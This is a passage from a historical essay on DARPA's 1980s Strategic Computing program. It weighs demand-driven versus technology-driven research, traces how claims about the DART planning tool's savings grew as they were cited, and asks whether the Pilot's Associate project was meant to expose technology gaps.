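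The Navy's program fits less well. The fleet set the requirements, its officers told the developers what to fix, and DARPA shaped much of its language research around the needs of Battle Management. This is close to what Cooper wanted. Demand seems able to bring a technology into use when it needs adapting, but not when it still needs inventing. Roland and Shiman come close to this view on their last page, where they accept that Cooper's approach works for projects such as the Apollo spacecraft, whose components were available or within reach.

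Roland and Shiman's broader statement that "the program went where the technology allowed" is harder to test. The explanation is partly circular, because the main evidence that a technology was ready is that its application succeeded.

Roland and Shiman also cite DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, as a planning success. DART scheduled the transport of American troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. They write that it "is said to have contributed enough" to the war to justify everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing.

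An earlier version of the claim appears in the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which Roland and Shiman cite elsewhere for the size of the AI market. It says DART "reportedly" more than offset all the money DARPA had put into AI research over thirty years. Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996) cites that report but leaves out "reportedly" and extends the claim to all US government AI research over thirty years. None of the three accounts gives a figure for what DART saved.

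The versions differ greatly in size. Strategic Computing spent about $20 million on its own AI research in 1986 and $23 million in 1987, while the Commerce Department estimated that the federal government spent about $150 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994. Roland and Shiman's version is therefore the easiest to believe, though it is still hearsay.

It is also unclear how far DART belonged to Strategic Computing. Tate describes it as the first demonstration system of a separate planning program, which DARPA ran with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory from 1989. However, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) names the sponsor as DARPA's Information Science and Technology Office, which had also run much of Strategic Computing. DART reasonably supports the claim that planning software was ready for use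 on the ground, but it is weak evidence that Strategic Computing paid for itself.

### Was exposing the gaps the point?

Banks and Lizza defend the Pilot's Associate by arguing that DARPA partly meant it to expose gaps in the technology. The Good Science Project offers some outside support, agreeing that the Pilot's Associate should not count as a failure from Cooper's point of view because it gave researchers a clearer idea of the conditions in which their work would have to function.

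This defense succeeds only if somebody worked on the gaps the project found, and in some cases somebody did. In 1983 DARPA approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to put a processor for AI programs on a single chip, provided that the company spent the same amount on software. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA had projects like the Pilot's Associate in mind. Lockheed's method of inferring a pilot's intentions also survived in the Army's helicopter program.

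But DARPA was cutting the research that might have filled the other gaps. Its annual funding for expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, but Schwartz reduced it to $3 million by 1990. Banks and Lizza published their list of missing technologies in 1991. DARPA had ordered the Pilot's Associate team in 1988 to deliver a working system, and the team had to do so without those technologies.

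The Navy's developers never faced such a change, because their program had aimed at a working system from the beginning.
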